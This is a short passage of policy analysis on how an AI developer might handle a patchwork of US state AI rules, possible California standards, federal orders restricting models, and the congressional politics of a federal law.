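Without a federal law, the developer would follow the strictest state rule on each subject and hire an Illinois auditor for 2028. If California passes Newsom's recommendations, its standards could become the national standard in practice, because few developers would give up that market. The Justice Department might challenge California's standards in court, but the developer would have to comply unless a judge suspended them. It would also need to prepare for sudden federal orders, for example by building a reliable way to restrict a model to approved customers. Otherwise it might have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic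 did in June 2026.

Whether Congress passes a federal floor in 2028 or no federal law at all depends mainly on the president. Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable, since some Republicans already back testing or emergency shutdown powers, but it would be much harder to get enough Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.
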